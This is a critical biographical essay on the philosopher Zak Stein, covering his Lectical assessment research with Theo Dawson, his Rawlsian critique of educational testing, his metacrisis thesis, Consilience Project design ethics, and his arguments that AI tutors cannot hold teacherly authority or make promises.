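# Zak Stein: His Work on Education, Technology and AI

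## Harvard, Lectica and the measurement of human development

Zachary (Zak) Stein is an American philosopher of education. He writes about how people develop, who gets to judge that development, and how technology affects it. His earliest research was on tests, specifically a method for scoring how complex a person's reasoning is.

Stein studied philosophy and religion at Hampshire College, then educational neuroscience, human development and the philosophy of education at Harvard. By the end of 2004 he was working with the psychologist Theo Dawson at Developmental Testing Service, the company from which the nonprofit Lectica grew. He completed his Harvard doctorate with the thesis *Tipping the Scales* (2014), and Routledge published the resulting book, *Social Justice and Educational Measurement*, in 2016. He published a second book, *Education in a Time Between Worlds*, in 2019. He later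 worked on civilizational risk at the Consilience Project and the Civilization Research Institute, and in 2026 he launched a research coalition on the psychological harms of AI.

Biographies of Stein disagree about when he co-founded Lectica's forerunner, Developmental Testing Service. ProSocial World's *Zachary Stein* says he was a student at Hampshire at the time, while the first-person text on the Ronin Institute's *Zak Stein* page, which other sites copy, says he was a student at Harvard. The records make Hampshire more likely. According to Lectica's *Mission statement*, Dawson set up the company in 2004 with her own money while she was a visiting professor at Hampshire. A grant report from the college, Marquez and Stillings's *Final Report on Activities Supported by Department of Energy Grant No. DE-FG02-02ER63397* (2005), reprints three papers by Dawson and Stein. Two of them, dated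 December 2004, list the company as Stein's affiliation, and the third lists Harvard. He was therefore at the company in its first year, apparently before Harvard, but these records don't show whether he was still enrolled at Hampshire. It is also unclear what "co-founder" meant. The Consilience Project's *About the Project* page calls him a co-founder, while Lectica's statement credits the founding to Dawson.

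### Skill theory and hierarchical complexity

In the nineteenth century, James Mark Baldwin described how children's reasoning develops in levels, and Jean Piaget built his theory of childhood stages on the same idea. Later researchers extended it to adults, usually one area of thinking at a time. Lawrence Kohlberg developed a stage scheme for moral judgment, and William Perry developed one for students' beliefs about knowledge.

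In 1980 Kurt Fischer, who later taught at Harvard, proposed a more general theory, called skill theory. It treats development as the building of increasingly complex skills, where a skill is something a person can do in a particular setting. This breaks with the popular picture of a child who is at a single stage. The same teenager may reason at one level about friendship and at a lower one about physics, and may manage more with a teacher's prompting than alone.

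Fischer's levels come in groups of three. A small child first handles single representations ("the tent is blue"), then relates one to another (if you disobey your father, he will get mad), then coordinates several aspects of several representations at once. At the next level, that whole system becomes a single abstraction, and the cycle starts again with abstractions. Hierarchical complexity, which increases with each level, is the number of layers of simpler ideas that a piece of reasoning coordinates, whatever its subject.

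Lectica illustrates this with a dilemma about a boy named Joe, whose father promised he could go to camp if he saved the money, and then changed his mind. At level 8 a child can use *trust* to describe what happened between Joe and his father. At level 9 *trustworthiness* appears, a quality made up of telling the truth, keeping secrets and keeping promises. At level 10 trust and respect can together be the basis of a relationship, and at level 11 *personal integrity* coordinates fairness, honesty and trustworthiness in how someone acts. Each idea includes the earlier ones. A ten-year-old can repeat the word "integrity", though, so the level depends on the argument around a phrase, not on the phrase alone.

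### From an answer to a score

Dawson turned these descriptions into a measuring instrument, the Lectical Assessment System, drawing on Fischer's theory and a scoring system by the psychologist Michael Commons. Test-takers answer open questions. In one Lectica test, managers read about a workplace dilemma, then describe the problem, propose two solutions, compare them and describe an ideal way of deciding such cases.

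In the human-scored version, an analyst first divided the transcript into segments, one for each question. For each segment, the analyst worked out what the person meant, how abstract the ideas were, and how the argument connected them. An argument might define a single idea, link one idea to another in a line, or coordinate several aspects of several ideas. The kind of idea and the kind of link together determine the level. The analyst then gave a finer score within that level, based on how fully the person had worked out their reasoning there, and averaged the scores across segments.

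Dawson and Stein describe how an analyst scored one man's statement about education. He had said that life without a good education could still be good, but would be richer with one, because your mind would be open to more things. The analyst at first took "richer" to mean money, which would have made it a concrete idea. Then she saw that he meant a fuller life. She now had two abstractions, an open mind and a richer life, with the first leading to the second, which is the pattern of level 10 (abstract mappings). She looked for signs of a higher level, but found that he considered only one person's point of view, so she kept the score at 10.

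That decision depends mostly on the word "richer", which nobody could score without understanding the sentence. This matters because computers now do the scoring. Lectica says its current system, introduced in 2014, uses a dictionary of words and phrases, each of which people have assigned to a quarter of a level. They place each item at the lowest level at which its simplest meaning would be useful. *Evidence*, for instance, first means something a person knows is true. Two phases later it means more or less proven facts that can persuade others, and by the middle of level 10 it means information from different sources that needs evaluating before use. The program analyzes how these items are distributed across a whole text. It reports results as four-digit numbers, with 100 points to a level, so 1150 is halfway through level 11.

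Lectica calls the program "way more accurate than human scorers". This claim is hard to interpret because the program's rules derive from human analysis of more than 50,000 assessments. The program can be more consistent than the people who did that analysis, but calling it more accurate requires a standard of correctness other than their judgments.

### Children and a bouncing ball

The clearest worked example of the method is a study of how children understand energy. Dawson and Stein published an article from the project in *Mind, Brain, and Education* in 2008, and their fuller 2004 draft is in the report by Marquez and Stillings. The study took place mainly in ninth-grade science classes (ages 14 to 15) in Springfield, Massachusetts. Six teachers gave their pupils a worksheet, the Energy Teaser, before and after a unit of about a week. One of its questions is what happens to the energy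 of a ball that drops from 100 centimetres and bounces back to 50.

The researchers interviewed 95 pupils before the unit and 44 afterwards. Of the 95, 50 were ninth-graders and nearly all the rest were younger. Stein scored every interview for its level, and an undergraduate separately coded what the pupils said, using 206 categories. The researchers combined the two analyses only after both were complete, to see which ideas appeared at which level. Dawson named this procedure developmental maieutics, after Socrates's word for intellectual midwifery.

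At level 7, the children had no idea of energy that applied to a ball, and explained that it bounced because it was bouncy. At level 8, some used the word "energy" to mean movement. One child explained that the bounces get lower because the energy is running out and, when asked what energy is, answered that it is speed. At level 9, pupils saw energy as a cause of motion. They spoke of it passing into the floor much as a liquid would, and took potential energy to be the mere possibility of energy, or the state of something that isn't moving. At level 10, they described kinetic and potential energy as two states that trade off against each other, and said that some of the ball's energy turned into heat and sound.

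Nobody in the study reached a full understanding of energy conservation, and Dawson and Stein hadn't expected anyone to. To see that energy is conserved when a real ball slows down, a pupil has to coordinate, in one system, the ideas that energy changes form and that it passes between objects. This is level 11 reasoning, which in their account rarely becomes typical before about the age of 20.

Dawson and Stein's main argument is that the idea "energy is movement" is a step toward the scientific concept of energy, because a child has to have this undifferentiated idea before splitting it into energy and motion. Many researchers had treated it as a misconception for teachers to replace. One physics educator had proposed leaving energy out of lessons until high school. Dawson and Stein agreed with him that the scientific concept needs abstract reasoning, but rejected the delay because pupils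 build that concept out of earlier, simpler ones.

What the pupils learned from the unit fits this reading. Among those at level 9, the share who said that energy can be lost or removed rose from 12 to 53 percent. At level 10, mentions of potential energy rose from 50 to 91 percent. The pupils had much the same lessons and seem to have understood them at the level they started from.

The evidence for growth, including how fast children progress, is weaker than the evidence for the order of the ideas. Only 13 pupils gave interviews both before and after the unit; 8 moved up and 1 moved down, with an average gain of about a fifth of a level. Of the 119 who filled in the worksheet twice, 80 stayed at the same level, 31 rose and 8 fell. Dawson and Stein put the average gain on the worksheet at about a quarter of a level, but this appears to be a mistake. In their table, every pupil who moved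 did so by half a level, which gives an average gain of roughly a tenth of a level. The average for all the ninth-graders interviewed was slightly lower after the unit than before it, though these were largely different pupils. Dawson and Stein describe the sample as one of convenience and the project as a first step.

The 2008 article examined whether the worksheet alone could show a pupil's level and whether teachers could score it with little training. The results encouraged the authors enough to put a free version online with a revised scoring guide.

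Stein contributed substantially to this work as a scorer, analyst and co-writer, but he did not invent the scale. Fischer supplied the theory, and Dawson built the scoring system, founded and funded the company, and drew up the coding scheme for the energy study. Stein also published papers with Dawson and Fischer on what stages are and on how to combine qualitative with quantitative research.

Another of his early papers with Dawson shows why anyone would want to score structure apart from content. They compared moral-judgment interviews with 72 schoolboys from the 1950s and early 1960s and 50 from the 1990s. Boys of the same age reasoned at about the same level in both periods. But the share who said that right and wrong depend on personal belief or opinion had gone from 8 to 32 percent. A scoring system that treated relativism as a stage could have mistaken a change in the culture for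 a change in mental development. (The two groups came from separate studies, so the historical comparison is itself a loose one.)

### How good is the ruler?

Two questions matter for any such test: whether it gives consistent results, and whether it measures what its makers think it measures.

The consistency figures are good. In *The LAS*, a summary of the evidence from around 2009, Dawson reports an internal consistency of at least .95, where 1 would be perfect. Human analysts agreed to within a quarter of a level 85 percent of the time. In the energy study, Dawson rescored 71 of Stein's segments, and their scores agreed to within two-fifths of a level on 92 percent of them.

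However, a quarter of a level, or 25 points, represents at least five years of growth for the average person at level 11 or above. By Lectica's own account, most adults perform at levels 10 and 11, and from level 11 up the average person gains between 0 and 5 points a year. A single human-scored result could therefore place someone roughly, but it could hardly show whether a year's course had helped them. Averages over large groups can reveal smaller changes, and computer scoring removes disagreement between raters, though not the other sources of error.

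On validity, Dawson relies partly on the Rasch model, a standard tool of test theory. It places people and tasks on one line, so that the chance of success depends only on the gap between the person's ability θ and the task's difficulty b. In its simplest form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If answers fit the model, one underlying dimension is enough to explain them. In 2005, Dawson, Fischer and two colleagues applied the model to the moral reasoning of 747 people aged 5 to 86. They found six levels in the expected order, and a pattern that suggests spurts and plateaus rather than steady accumulation. Among adults, education predicted a person's level better than age did. Dawson also argues from the Lectical scale's agreement with older instruments. Its scores fell within half a level of those from other developmental systems at least 85 percent of the time.

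These results are evidence that the scale detects an orderly pattern. But the older instruments come from the same family of theories, so we would expect some agreement. That agreement doesn't show, for example, whether people with higher scores make better decisions, or whether a quite different theory would explain the same answers.

Another worry is that the test measures verbal skill. Lectica describes its scale as a refinement of the *verbal* range of Fischer's, and a person who thinks well but writes badly will presumably score low. Chad Stewart, Zach Smith and Norio Suzuki, who use such tests with clients, argue in *A Practitioners' Perspective on Developmental Models, Metrics and Community* that work on development needs more than language-based stage scores, however reliable. The usual reply is that a score describes one performance and not the whole person, and that fancy words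 without the matching argument don't earn a high level. That reply was stronger when a human analyst read every answer. A pilot study listed in Lectica's *Articles & media* gives the practitioners some support. Among ten people on a coaching course, those who reported more personal transformation tended to show less growth on the scale. The sample is too small to settle much, but the result suggests that the score measures something different from the change people feel.

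Others doubt that one scale can serve every subject. Dawson and Stein acknowledged in 2004 that most researchers on children's scientific ideas rejected a general developmental sequence or saw no use for one. Defenders compare the scale to a thermometer, which measures soup and bathwater on the same scale and doesn't imply that hotter is better. Dempsey, in *The Lectical Scale*, adds that the stage models for different subjects describe the same levels of complexity once structure is separated from content. Skill theory helps this defence because it requires only that the same scale apply to every subject, not that a person score the same in each. But the thermometer comparison is generous, because physics gives independent ways of checking a temperature and nothing comparable exists for hierarchical complexity.

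The shortage of outside tests seems the most serious problem. Dawson wrote or co-wrote every study cited in her own summary. Researchers elsewhere have used the scale in doctoral theses on city managers and Australian leaders, and in an analysis of the sources of the Pentateuch, but using the scale does not test whether it is accurate.

In *Models, Metrics, and Measurement in Developmental Psychology*, Stein and Heikkinen (2009) criticized weak quality control in a field whose tests people were already using to redesign communities. Their preliminary review found that only the Lectical system and its close relative, the Hierarchical Complexity Scoring System, had the statistical calibration to justify assessing individuals. Both authors were insiders who had worked with Dawson, but the standard they proposed was public. Later that year, in *Editorial*, Murray (2009) introduced several responses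 to the paper in the same journal.

### Rawls and the uses of tests

A test can be accurate and still do harm. In his doctoral work, Stein moved from studying how well tests measure to asking what a society should be allowed to do with the results. He took his method from the political philosopher John Rawls.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asks which rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know their place in it, including whether they would be rich or gifted. He argues that they would first secure equal basic liberties for everyone. They would then allow inequalities only where positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and where the inequalities benefit the worst-off most. Rawls also ranks justice above efficiency, so producing more in total isn't enough to justify an arrangement.

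Stein applies this way of thinking to educational measurement. In his view, tests help determine who gets what kind of education, so they can secure just arrangements or block them. He distinguishes efficiency-oriented from justice-oriented testing. Roughly, the first serves the system's need to sort, select and manage large numbers of pupils cheaply, while the second helps give each pupil what they are owed, above all an education that fits what they need to learn. Someone who didn't know whether they would learn quickly or slowly might well accept a test that shows teachers what to teach next, but would have much less reason to accept one used only to decide which pupils to stop teaching.

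Stein then examines three episodes from American history. In the early twentieth century, schools adopted IQ-style tests on a large scale and used them to sort children into different tracks. The Educational Testing Service, founded in 1947, made college admission testing national infrastructure. The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in 2002, required yearly tests in reading and mathematics, with penalties for schools that missed their targets.

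The last case is the hardest for the distinction. The law also made schools report results separately for poor children and for racial minorities, so that good averages could no longer hide them, and that is surely an aim of justice. Yet the scores were used mostly to put pressure on schools. College admission tests are similarly mixed, since they helped some talented outsiders get in while ranking everyone else. One might object that nearly every real test serves both purposes, and that schools with limited money can't ignore efficiency. Stein can partly answer this with Rawls's ranking, which lets efficiency count only within arrangements that are already fair. That leaves much to argue about in any actual school district, but it at least focuses the argument, rightly, on what people do with the scores.

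Stein isn't against standardized tests. He ends the thesis with what he calls speculative design principles for better ones and a case for radically democratic school reform. In a 2010 chapter, he, Dawson and Fischer had already described standardized tests that would be based on research on learning and would also help pupils learn.

Lectica's own tests are open to the same scrutiny. The organisation publishes benchmarks, labelled "rough (very)", that match scores to school grades and jobs. Ninth-grade coursework corresponds to scores of 1005 to 1105, and jobs up to chief executive of a medium-sized organisation correspond to 1110 to 1250. Trained analysts could differ by 25 points and still count as agreeing. A teacher could use a score of 1100 to choose the next lesson, but an employer could also use it, despite that margin, to turn down an applicant.

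## From school reform to the metacrisis

In his first book, Stein asked which tests a fair society could accept. In his second, *Education in a Time Between Worlds* (2019), he took up the larger question of whether schools in anything like their present form could prepare people for the century ahead, and concluded that they couldn't.

Stein had been moving in this direction for a decade. In the 2009 paper *Educational Crises and the Scramble for Usable Knowledge*, he argued that global problems were starting to demand more of people than they could do. He expected this gap to create a market for anything that promised to develop human abilities, and he warned his colleagues against bypassing peer review to sell directly to customers. In 2020 he said on episode 60 of *The Jim Rutt Show* that thinking about education had led him to the subject of civilizational collapse before he really knew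 that anyone studied it. His example was nuclear power, whose waste stays dangerous for thousands of years. Somebody has to keep training experts for that long, and if the training stops, a few deaths could leave nobody who knows how to manage the waste.

This also gave a new purpose to his earlier work on testing. He told Rutt that unfair tests are inefficient in the long run because they destroy the motivation people need to learn difficult things.

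### What would replace schools

Stein sees education as all the ways one generation equips the next, and schooling as only one way of organizing it. In his account, before modern public schooling, a few people learned Latin under religious authorities who beat them, while everyone else learned in guilds, at home and in the community. Education existed before modern schools, so it could continue if they ended.

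He thinks that end is near. In *Education In A Time Between Worlds* (2018), an early release of part of a chapter, he calls the years from 2000 to 2050 a turning point for humanity and the planet. He draws partly on the idea of the Anthropocene, a new geological epoch brought about by human activity. (Geologists voted against making it a formal epoch in 2024, but the term is still widely used.) He also draws on world-systems analysis, sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein's approach, which treats capitalism as a single system that emerged in the sixteenth century and is now reaching its limits. He adds an identity crisis, in which governments, banks and schools lose their legitimacy and people no longer share an ethical outlook. He thinks grades, class rank, age groups and separate subjects belong to the order that is ending.

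The dates are much less certain than the trends. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air each year, but nobody has a comparable way to tell when a world-system is about to end.

Stein would gut school buildings and refit them as public hubs, each a mixture of library, museum, co-working space, computer lab and daycare. He doesn't want to close the schools, sell them to companies or send the children home. "Citizen-teacher-scientists" would staff the hubs, where people of all ages could find temporary classes, apprenticeships and career advice. Attendance would be voluntary. To give parents time to take part, he proposes a basic income for everyone or stipends for parents who help with teaching. According to Musing Mind, which interviewed him about the book, these ideas belong to a set of thirteen "social miracles" that also includes total planetary demilitarization. Stein calls the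 exercise design fiction, meaning a detailed sketch of a possible world.

Stein's proposal is a sketch, so it would be unfair to expect a budget, but voluntary attendance is a problem even at this level of detail. Compulsory schooling is how a society reaches children whose parents are absent or would rather have them earning money. Voluntary hubs would probably serve keen families first, and a stipend for active parents does little for a child whose parents aren't active. By the standard Stein had borrowed from Rawls to judge tests, the system should be designed for these children.

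Stein had high hopes for educational technology, which could put "almost unlimited knowledge in the palm of every person's hand" and connect people who wanted to learn something with people who could teach it. But he feared the technology that companies were actually building. He thought much of it rested on a crude form of human capital theory, which treats education as an investment in people's future productivity. A search engine supplies information, but it doesn't challenge learners or take account of what they are ready for, and it leaves all the choices to them. Stein wanted a computer to work like a blackboard or textbook, starting a conversation or an activity that people would then continue without it.

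### The metacrisis as an educational crisis

The word "metacrisis" refers to the claim that today's separate global crises share underlying causes and that we have to understand them together. The Consilience Project, an online publication Stein helped found, uses the word for these interconnected problems and the dynamics that produce them. Stein's own use is more psychological. In *Education is the Metacrisis* (2022), which the British charity Perspectiva first published under another title in December 2019, he locates the metacrisis in how people understand themselves and the world.

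Stein explains the metacrisis with the example of getting lost in the woods. Losing the map is the crisis. The metacrisis is panicking, convincing yourself that you know the way to camp and running until you are exhausted, because you can no longer learn where you are. He thinks societies do something similar when they adopt numerical targets without knowing what they ought to measure, just to feel that they are making progress.

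The argument begins with the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's premise that a society continues only if each new generation acquires the abilities to run it, reasons to accept its institutions and a sense that life in it has meaning. Stein uses the word "education" for whatever accomplishes this, so education in his sense comes before politics.

His next premise, which he credits to the American philosopher John Dewey, is that a more complex society needs more sophisticated education. A farming village can carry on after losing its best-trained member, but a country with reactors and power grids depends on thousands of people whose training takes decades.

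Stein then claims that this transmission is now breaking down in four ways. People struggle to work out what is true (which he calls the sense-making crisis), increasingly lack the skills to keep complicated systems working (capability), no longer trust those in charge (legitimacy), and doubt that any of it has a purpose (meaning).

He adds that nobody can repair one of these without addressing the others. Science and engineering courses address capability, while therapy and spiritual retreats address meaning. But scientists whose lives have no meaning "create monstrosities", he writes, and people with plenty of meaning but no skills are easily led. He thinks modern schooling covers only two of the four, but he is unclear about which two. In one place he says schools serve legitimacy and sense-making, and in another he says they serve sense-making and capability.

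Stein concludes that the most pressing problems are in our minds, and that solving the others depends on a new kind of education that deals with all four at once.

The first two premises are reasonable, but it is hard to get from them to the conclusion. That a society can't survive without education doesn't show that bad education causes its problems, just as a city's need for water doesn't make all its troubles a water crisis. Stein has to show that failures of learning are driving climate change or the arms race. He relies mostly on the claim that our problems have outgrown our abilities, but he measures neither, which is surprising because he had spent years scoring the complexity of people's reasoning.

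### Could anything refute it?

The thesis may also be too broad to be proved wrong. In 2009 Stein defined education as "any process intentionally undertaken to promote human development", and by 2019 he was using the word for the way a whole society renews itself. If education is defined that broadly, almost any disaster can be counted as confirmation. If a banking system collapsed because regulators didn't understand the risks, that would be a capability crisis. If they understood but didn't care, it would be a crisis of meaning, and if they cared but no one obeyed them, it would be a crisis of legitimacy. The scheme can also be extended. When others suggested adding "where?" and "when?" to its questions, Stein agreed that there were more aspects to consider. Yet in the 2009 paper he had told his own field to avoid arguments that insulate an approach from criticism.

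One reply is that Stein offers a way of looking at things, which has to be useful but doesn't have to be refutable. He borrows from the seventeenth-century Czech educator John Amos Comenius the idea of seeing all human life in terms of education. The four questions are somewhat useful in this way, since anyone planning a coding camp or a meditation course can ask which of the four it leaves out.

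But Stein also writes that changes in education are ultimately the cause of every political revolution. That is a claim about history, and it needs evidence even if it is presented as a perspective.

Rutt asked Stein what would follow if oppressive schooling proved to be a good way to keep a society stable. Stein answered that it might work for a while but would eventually wear down the motivation people need to learn complex skills, and he pointed to research on children who grow up with trauma. This prediction looks easier to test than some other parts of the thesis, but it is hard to check because it has no time limit. The Soviet Union trained first-rate physicists for decades and then collapsed, so either side could cite it as evidence.

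### Education or incentives

The main rival explanation is that people often understand a problem well but still have strong reasons to keep causing it. For example, several fishing crews may all know that the fish are running out. A crew that stops on its own goes broke while the others take its share, so they all keep fishing. This is a multipolar trap, and teaching the crews more about fish won't get them out of it. The hiker in Stein's example is alone and wants only to get back to camp, so the comparison leaves out conflicts of interest.

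The evidence for this explanation includes *Reality Check* (2025), a document from the Civilization Research Institute, where Stein has worked. It blames global risk on perverse incentives, multipolar traps and the tendency of ruthless people to rise to power. One of its few success stories is the campaign against Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch from drinking water. Education, simple filters and better hygiene nearly eliminated the disease, and no powerful industry stood to lose. By contrast, the chemical company DuPont resisted limits on gases that damage the ozone layer until it had patented replacements.

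The institute's most telling example is AI. OpenAI began as a nonprofit meant to reduce the dangers of a commercial race, then joined the race. Some of its staff left over safety concerns and founded Anthropic, which became another competitor. These people had thought about the danger more than almost anyone, so it is hard to explain their part in the race by a lack of understanding.

*Reality Check* is one-sided. For instance, it notes that about as many people live in extreme poverty now as in 1800. The world's population has grown roughly eightfold since then, so the share of people in extreme poverty has fallen to about an eighth of what it was. However, the paper's argument about incentives doesn't depend on such figures.

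Part of the reply from Stein's side comes from the same document, in which the Civilization Research Institute says that "the conditioning of the mind", including what people notice and want, underlies the incentives. People create incentives, and before they can be changed, enough people have to want different ones and know how to build them. In What Is Emerging, a 2022 interview, Stein argued that people who redesign governments and economies with their present outlook will only create worse problems. He also conceded that people who work on AI and nuclear security are hard to argue with, because if they fail, "education is for nothing." So even if education matters most in the long run, it may not be the most urgent task.

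It isn't clear from history whether people or institutions change first. Rutt argued that the United States ended feudalism partly by writing a constitution, though life on the frontier had already changed the people who adopted it. Stein agreed, and pointed to Comenius, who was calling for universal education more than a century earlier. But in Stein's account, mass public schooling followed the revolutions, and states built it for their own purposes. That fits Rutt's view, that people and institutions change together, better than the claim that education causes every revolution.

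Stein had written that a new society would need a new kind of human, and Rutt also objected that the Khmer Rouge had wanted one too. Stein replied that he meant learning, not force or biological engineering, and that we already change people whenever we build something new. The electrical grid, for example, produced people who can't start a fire. He argued that if technology is going to change us anyway, we should take responsibility for how it does.

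### The Consilience Project

This is the subject of the best-known Consilience Project essay that bears on Stein's work. The project set out to explain why the public struggles to make sense of the world during rapid technological change. It was active by October 2021, when Stein discussed propaganda on Rutt's podcast in *Propaganda and the Information War* (2021). It still publishes, but no longer regularly.

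Its publisher, the Civilization Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that aims to prevent civilizational risks and improve how societies coordinate. It runs the project, circulates private papers on catastrophic risk, and advises public and private leaders, according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at Civilization Research Institute*.

Daniel Schmachtenberger, a social philosopher who works on catastrophic risk, is responsible for the project's strategy. Stein also works on strategy and has an editorial role. The two already knew each other, partly through the Neurohacker Collective, where Stein was a scientific adviser.

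The project attributes its essays to the whole group so that readers will judge the content and writers can speak freely. The institute takes responsibility for the views. Stein has presented some of the essays in public, but this doesn't make him their sole author. A drawback of the policy is that readers can't tell whether the person writing about a subject such as eating disorders knows the research on it.

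### What a bathroom scale does

The Consilience Project's *Technology is Not Values Neutral*, from around 2022, illustrates its claim with the bathroom scale. The scale shows people exactly what they weigh every morning. Blood pressure and fitness are better measures of health, but the scale doesn't show them, so people focus on weight. Although nobody designed the scale to have this effect, people start to treat a lower number as the goal, and industries grow up to help them reach it. Someone can then become thinner and less healthy while the number on the scale improves.

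The writers add that cases of anorexia rose as scales became more common. This is weak evidence, since fashion, advertising and diagnosis also changed over the twentieth century, but the rest of the example doesn't depend on it. The example closely resembles Stein's complaint about school tests, where an easily collected number displaces what people cared about.

The project calls design that ignores such effects "nihilistic design." The designers needn't be cynics; they assume that people get their values from families, churches and schools, that a tool is only as good or bad as its user, and that engineers can therefore ignore the question of values. The project sees this attitude in Facebook, whose approach it summarizes as connecting people and leaving the rest up to them. It distinguishes this attitude from the older, optimistic belief that technology automatically does good and from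 the Luddite belief that it automatically does harm.

They call their alternative axiological design, after axiology, the philosophical study of value. Designers would start with ethics, before any engineering, and treat a product's effects on habits, attention and relationships as part of its specification. They would also study the whole group of technologies that the product joins. A smartphone was optional at first, but once everyone else had one, going without became a serious disadvantage, and no one could have seen this by examining a single phone. The writers don't redesign the scale, but one can imagine a version that shows only a monthly trend.

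It is hard to ask designers to plan for effects that the writers themselves insist are often impossible to predict. They trace changes in religion and the status of women to the plow, and no early farmer could have foreseen those changes. Stein discussed this difficulty with Rutt in *Ending Nihilistic Design*, as well as the obvious partial answer, which is to monitor what a product does to people and change it in response. Incentives are also a problem. The writers observe that groups that refuse a new technology lose power to those that adopt it. A company that holds back a profitable but harmful feature may lose out in the same way, unless the law restrains its rivals too. The writers mention regulation but expect more from design.

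Most philosophers of technology reject the idea that technology is neutral, as Miller notes in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, but it remains unclear whether values can literally be "baked into" a device or whether the phrase is only a figure of speech. Either way, a designer who can see that a product will encourage a harmful habit has a reason to change it.

### Are values real?

Someone still has to decide which habits are harmful. Rutt, who had to recite the Lord's Prayer at school in the 1960s, asked Stein who would choose the values taught in a new education. Stein called this one of the deepest questions in his field. If values are only preferences, any choice looks like one group imposing its tastes on everyone else.

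Stein's most ambitious answer comes from the Center for World Philosophy and Religion, which he founded with the spiritual teacher Marc Gafni and the philosopher Ken Wilber. *First Principles and First Values* (2024) appeared under the name David J. Temple, a pseudonym for joint work mainly by Gafni and Stein. Wilber also contributed to this book. *Introduction from the New Book on "First Principles & First Values"* argues that value is a basic feature of the universe, like matter or energy, and existed before life did. If so, people discover values and can be mistaken about them, and designers who ignore values are ignoring something real.

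Their main illustration is intimacy, which they define by a formula:

Intimacy = shared identity × [relative] otherness × mutuality (recognition + feeling + value + purpose)

They say the formula is only a compact way of stating a definition, not mathematics. A family fits the definition because its members share an identity and care about one another while remaining different people. The formula is then applied to atoms, in which particles join into a larger whole while remaining distinct.

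But the definition requires recognition, feeling and purpose, and nothing in physics suggests that a proton has any of these. The example works only for a reader who already believes that even the smallest particles have something like feeling, which is what the authors need to prove. They do say the full arguments will come in later books.

Stein's case for better schools and better design doesn't require a view about atoms. He gave Rutt a more modest version of his position, in the tradition of Kant, Rawls and Habermas, which holds that moral questions have better and worse answers that people can reach by reasoning. That position is a sufficient basis for criticizing a tool that harms its users.

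## AI tutors and the authority of teachers

An AI tutor is a program, usually a chatbot, that explains a subject, sets problems and responds to a pupil's answers. AI tutoring involves both of Stein's main subjects, how people learn and how technology changes what they value. In early 2023 he said it would be "the thing that saves us or completely destroys us", according to the transcript of Singularity's *Transforming Education to Prevent Catastrophe*. He added that no educational technology should make human relationships obsolete, and he has maintained that view since.

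Stein gave his reasons to the podcast host Nate Hagens in The Great Simplification's *Values, Education, AI and the Metacrisis* (2024), recorded on 21 March. Late that year he wrote up the philosophical part in *The Personhood Conferral Problem* (2024), a position paper for a symposium in Sydney. He went over all of it again with Rutt in The Jim Rutt Show's *Zak Stein on K-12 Education in the AI Era* (2025), released on 27 May.

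### What makes someone a teacher

"Teacherly authority" is Stein's term for the standing that lets one person guide another's learning because the learner has reason to trust them. He gave Rutt the example of an adult and a child who need a fire because it is getting cold. Both know that only the adult can light one. The child wants to learn and the adult wants to teach, so they attend to the same flint and kindling, each aware of the other's attention. Psychologists call this joint attention. Stein follows the psychologist Michael Tomasello in thinking that long periods of it, together with language, let humans pass on skills and improve them over generations.

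The learner grants this authority temporarily. Stein said on The Great Simplification that a good teacher expects the pupil to catch up and perhaps go further. Authority is illegitimate when someone holds it only through a job in a bureaucracy, without knowing more than the pupil or wanting the pupil's good. He thinks children notice the difference. In his conversation with Rutt, he worried about pupils who meet so many bad teachers that they grow cynical about all authority and can't recognize a good teacher.

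A chatbot can easily have more information than a pupil, but people dispute whether it can want what is good for the pupil or take responsibility for what it teaches.

### Why a machine can't promise

Stein takes his argument from the philosophy of language, especially Robert Brandom's work. On this view, asserting something means taking on a commitment, and language works because people hold one another to what they say. A shopkeeper who hangs a "closed" sign on the door but keeps selling owes people an explanation, and if this happens often enough, the sign stops meaning anything.

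Stein thinks nobody can hold a language model to what it says, however fluent it is, just as nobody can hold a calculator to its answers. A calculator displays 4 after someone enters 2 + 2 because its circuits cause it to. A person who gives the same answer also has to accept what follows from it, for instance that four minus two is two, and others can object if she doesn't. Stein illustrated the difference for Rutt by promising to bring him a glass of water the following week. A person who seriously makes such a promise and breaks it has let someone down, while a machine that produces the same sentence and doesn't bring the water has only malfunctioned.

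In his view, training doesn't change this. Companies improve chatbots partly by having people rate their answers, which looks a little like the approval and disapproval that shape a child. But a child, unlike a chatbot, has something to lose, such as self-esteem or a place in the group.

Stein concludes that machines can't have the social standing of persons. He calls the question of whether to grant them that standing the personhood conferral problem, and compares it with the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the values its makers intend. Stein writes that it would be catastrophic to fail at alignment or to succeed in conferring personhood on machines. Children readily respond to a patient, fluent voice as they would to a person. If the voice also answers every question, a child may come to treat it as the judge of what is true, and later of how to live. He fears that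 a generation will eventually be raised more by machines than by people and no longer feel that it belongs to the same species as its elders.

Stein claims that no machine could ever make a promise. This is plausible for today's chatbots but harder to defend for all machines. Human brains are causal systems too, and people still take on obligations, so being a causal system can't be what rules machines out. If, as he says, a community confers the status needed to make promises, he also has to explain why it could never rightly confer it on a machine that kept its commitments and lost its standing if it broke them. Corporations are an awkward case for him because they have no bodies or feelings, yet they sign contracts that courts enforce. He mentions corporate personhood only in a footnote, where he calls it a catastrophic error.

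Stein also made a weaker argument to Hagens. He said the nature of the good life is a "non-computable problem", which human brains can solve and machines can't. In mathematics, a non-computable problem is one that no step-by-step procedure can solve in every case, and nobody has shown that brains solve problems of that kind.

Schools may not need to settle any of this. Textbooks can't make promises either, and children learn from them because authors, publishers and schools are responsible for the contents. A company could be responsible for an AI tutor in the same way. Stein asked Rutt who would be responsible if a machine lied to a child, and suggested that nobody clearly would be, but a law could assign that responsibility. He has a better reply, which is that an AI tutor, unlike a textbook, can be mistaken for a person.

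Stein offers little direct evidence that children start to defer to an AI tutor over the adults around them. His favourite example is ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a therapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, found that his secretary wanted him out of the room while she typed to it. This shows how readily an adult will confide in a program, but it doesn't show that a child will believe one over a teacher.

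### Lost skills

Stein also shares a separate and more common worry about AI in schools, that pupils will stop learning to do things for themselves. Rutt told him about learning to fly around 2013 without satellite navigation, working out the effect of the wind for himself. A pilot who relied on satellite navigation would have reached the same airports with less skill. Stein distinguishes tools that leave people stronger after they stop using them from tools that work like an exoskeleton, which lifts the weight but builds no muscle. He also separates losing a skill from never acquiring it. A veteran programmer who hands work to AI still knows how to program, while a beginner can get the same result without ever learning.

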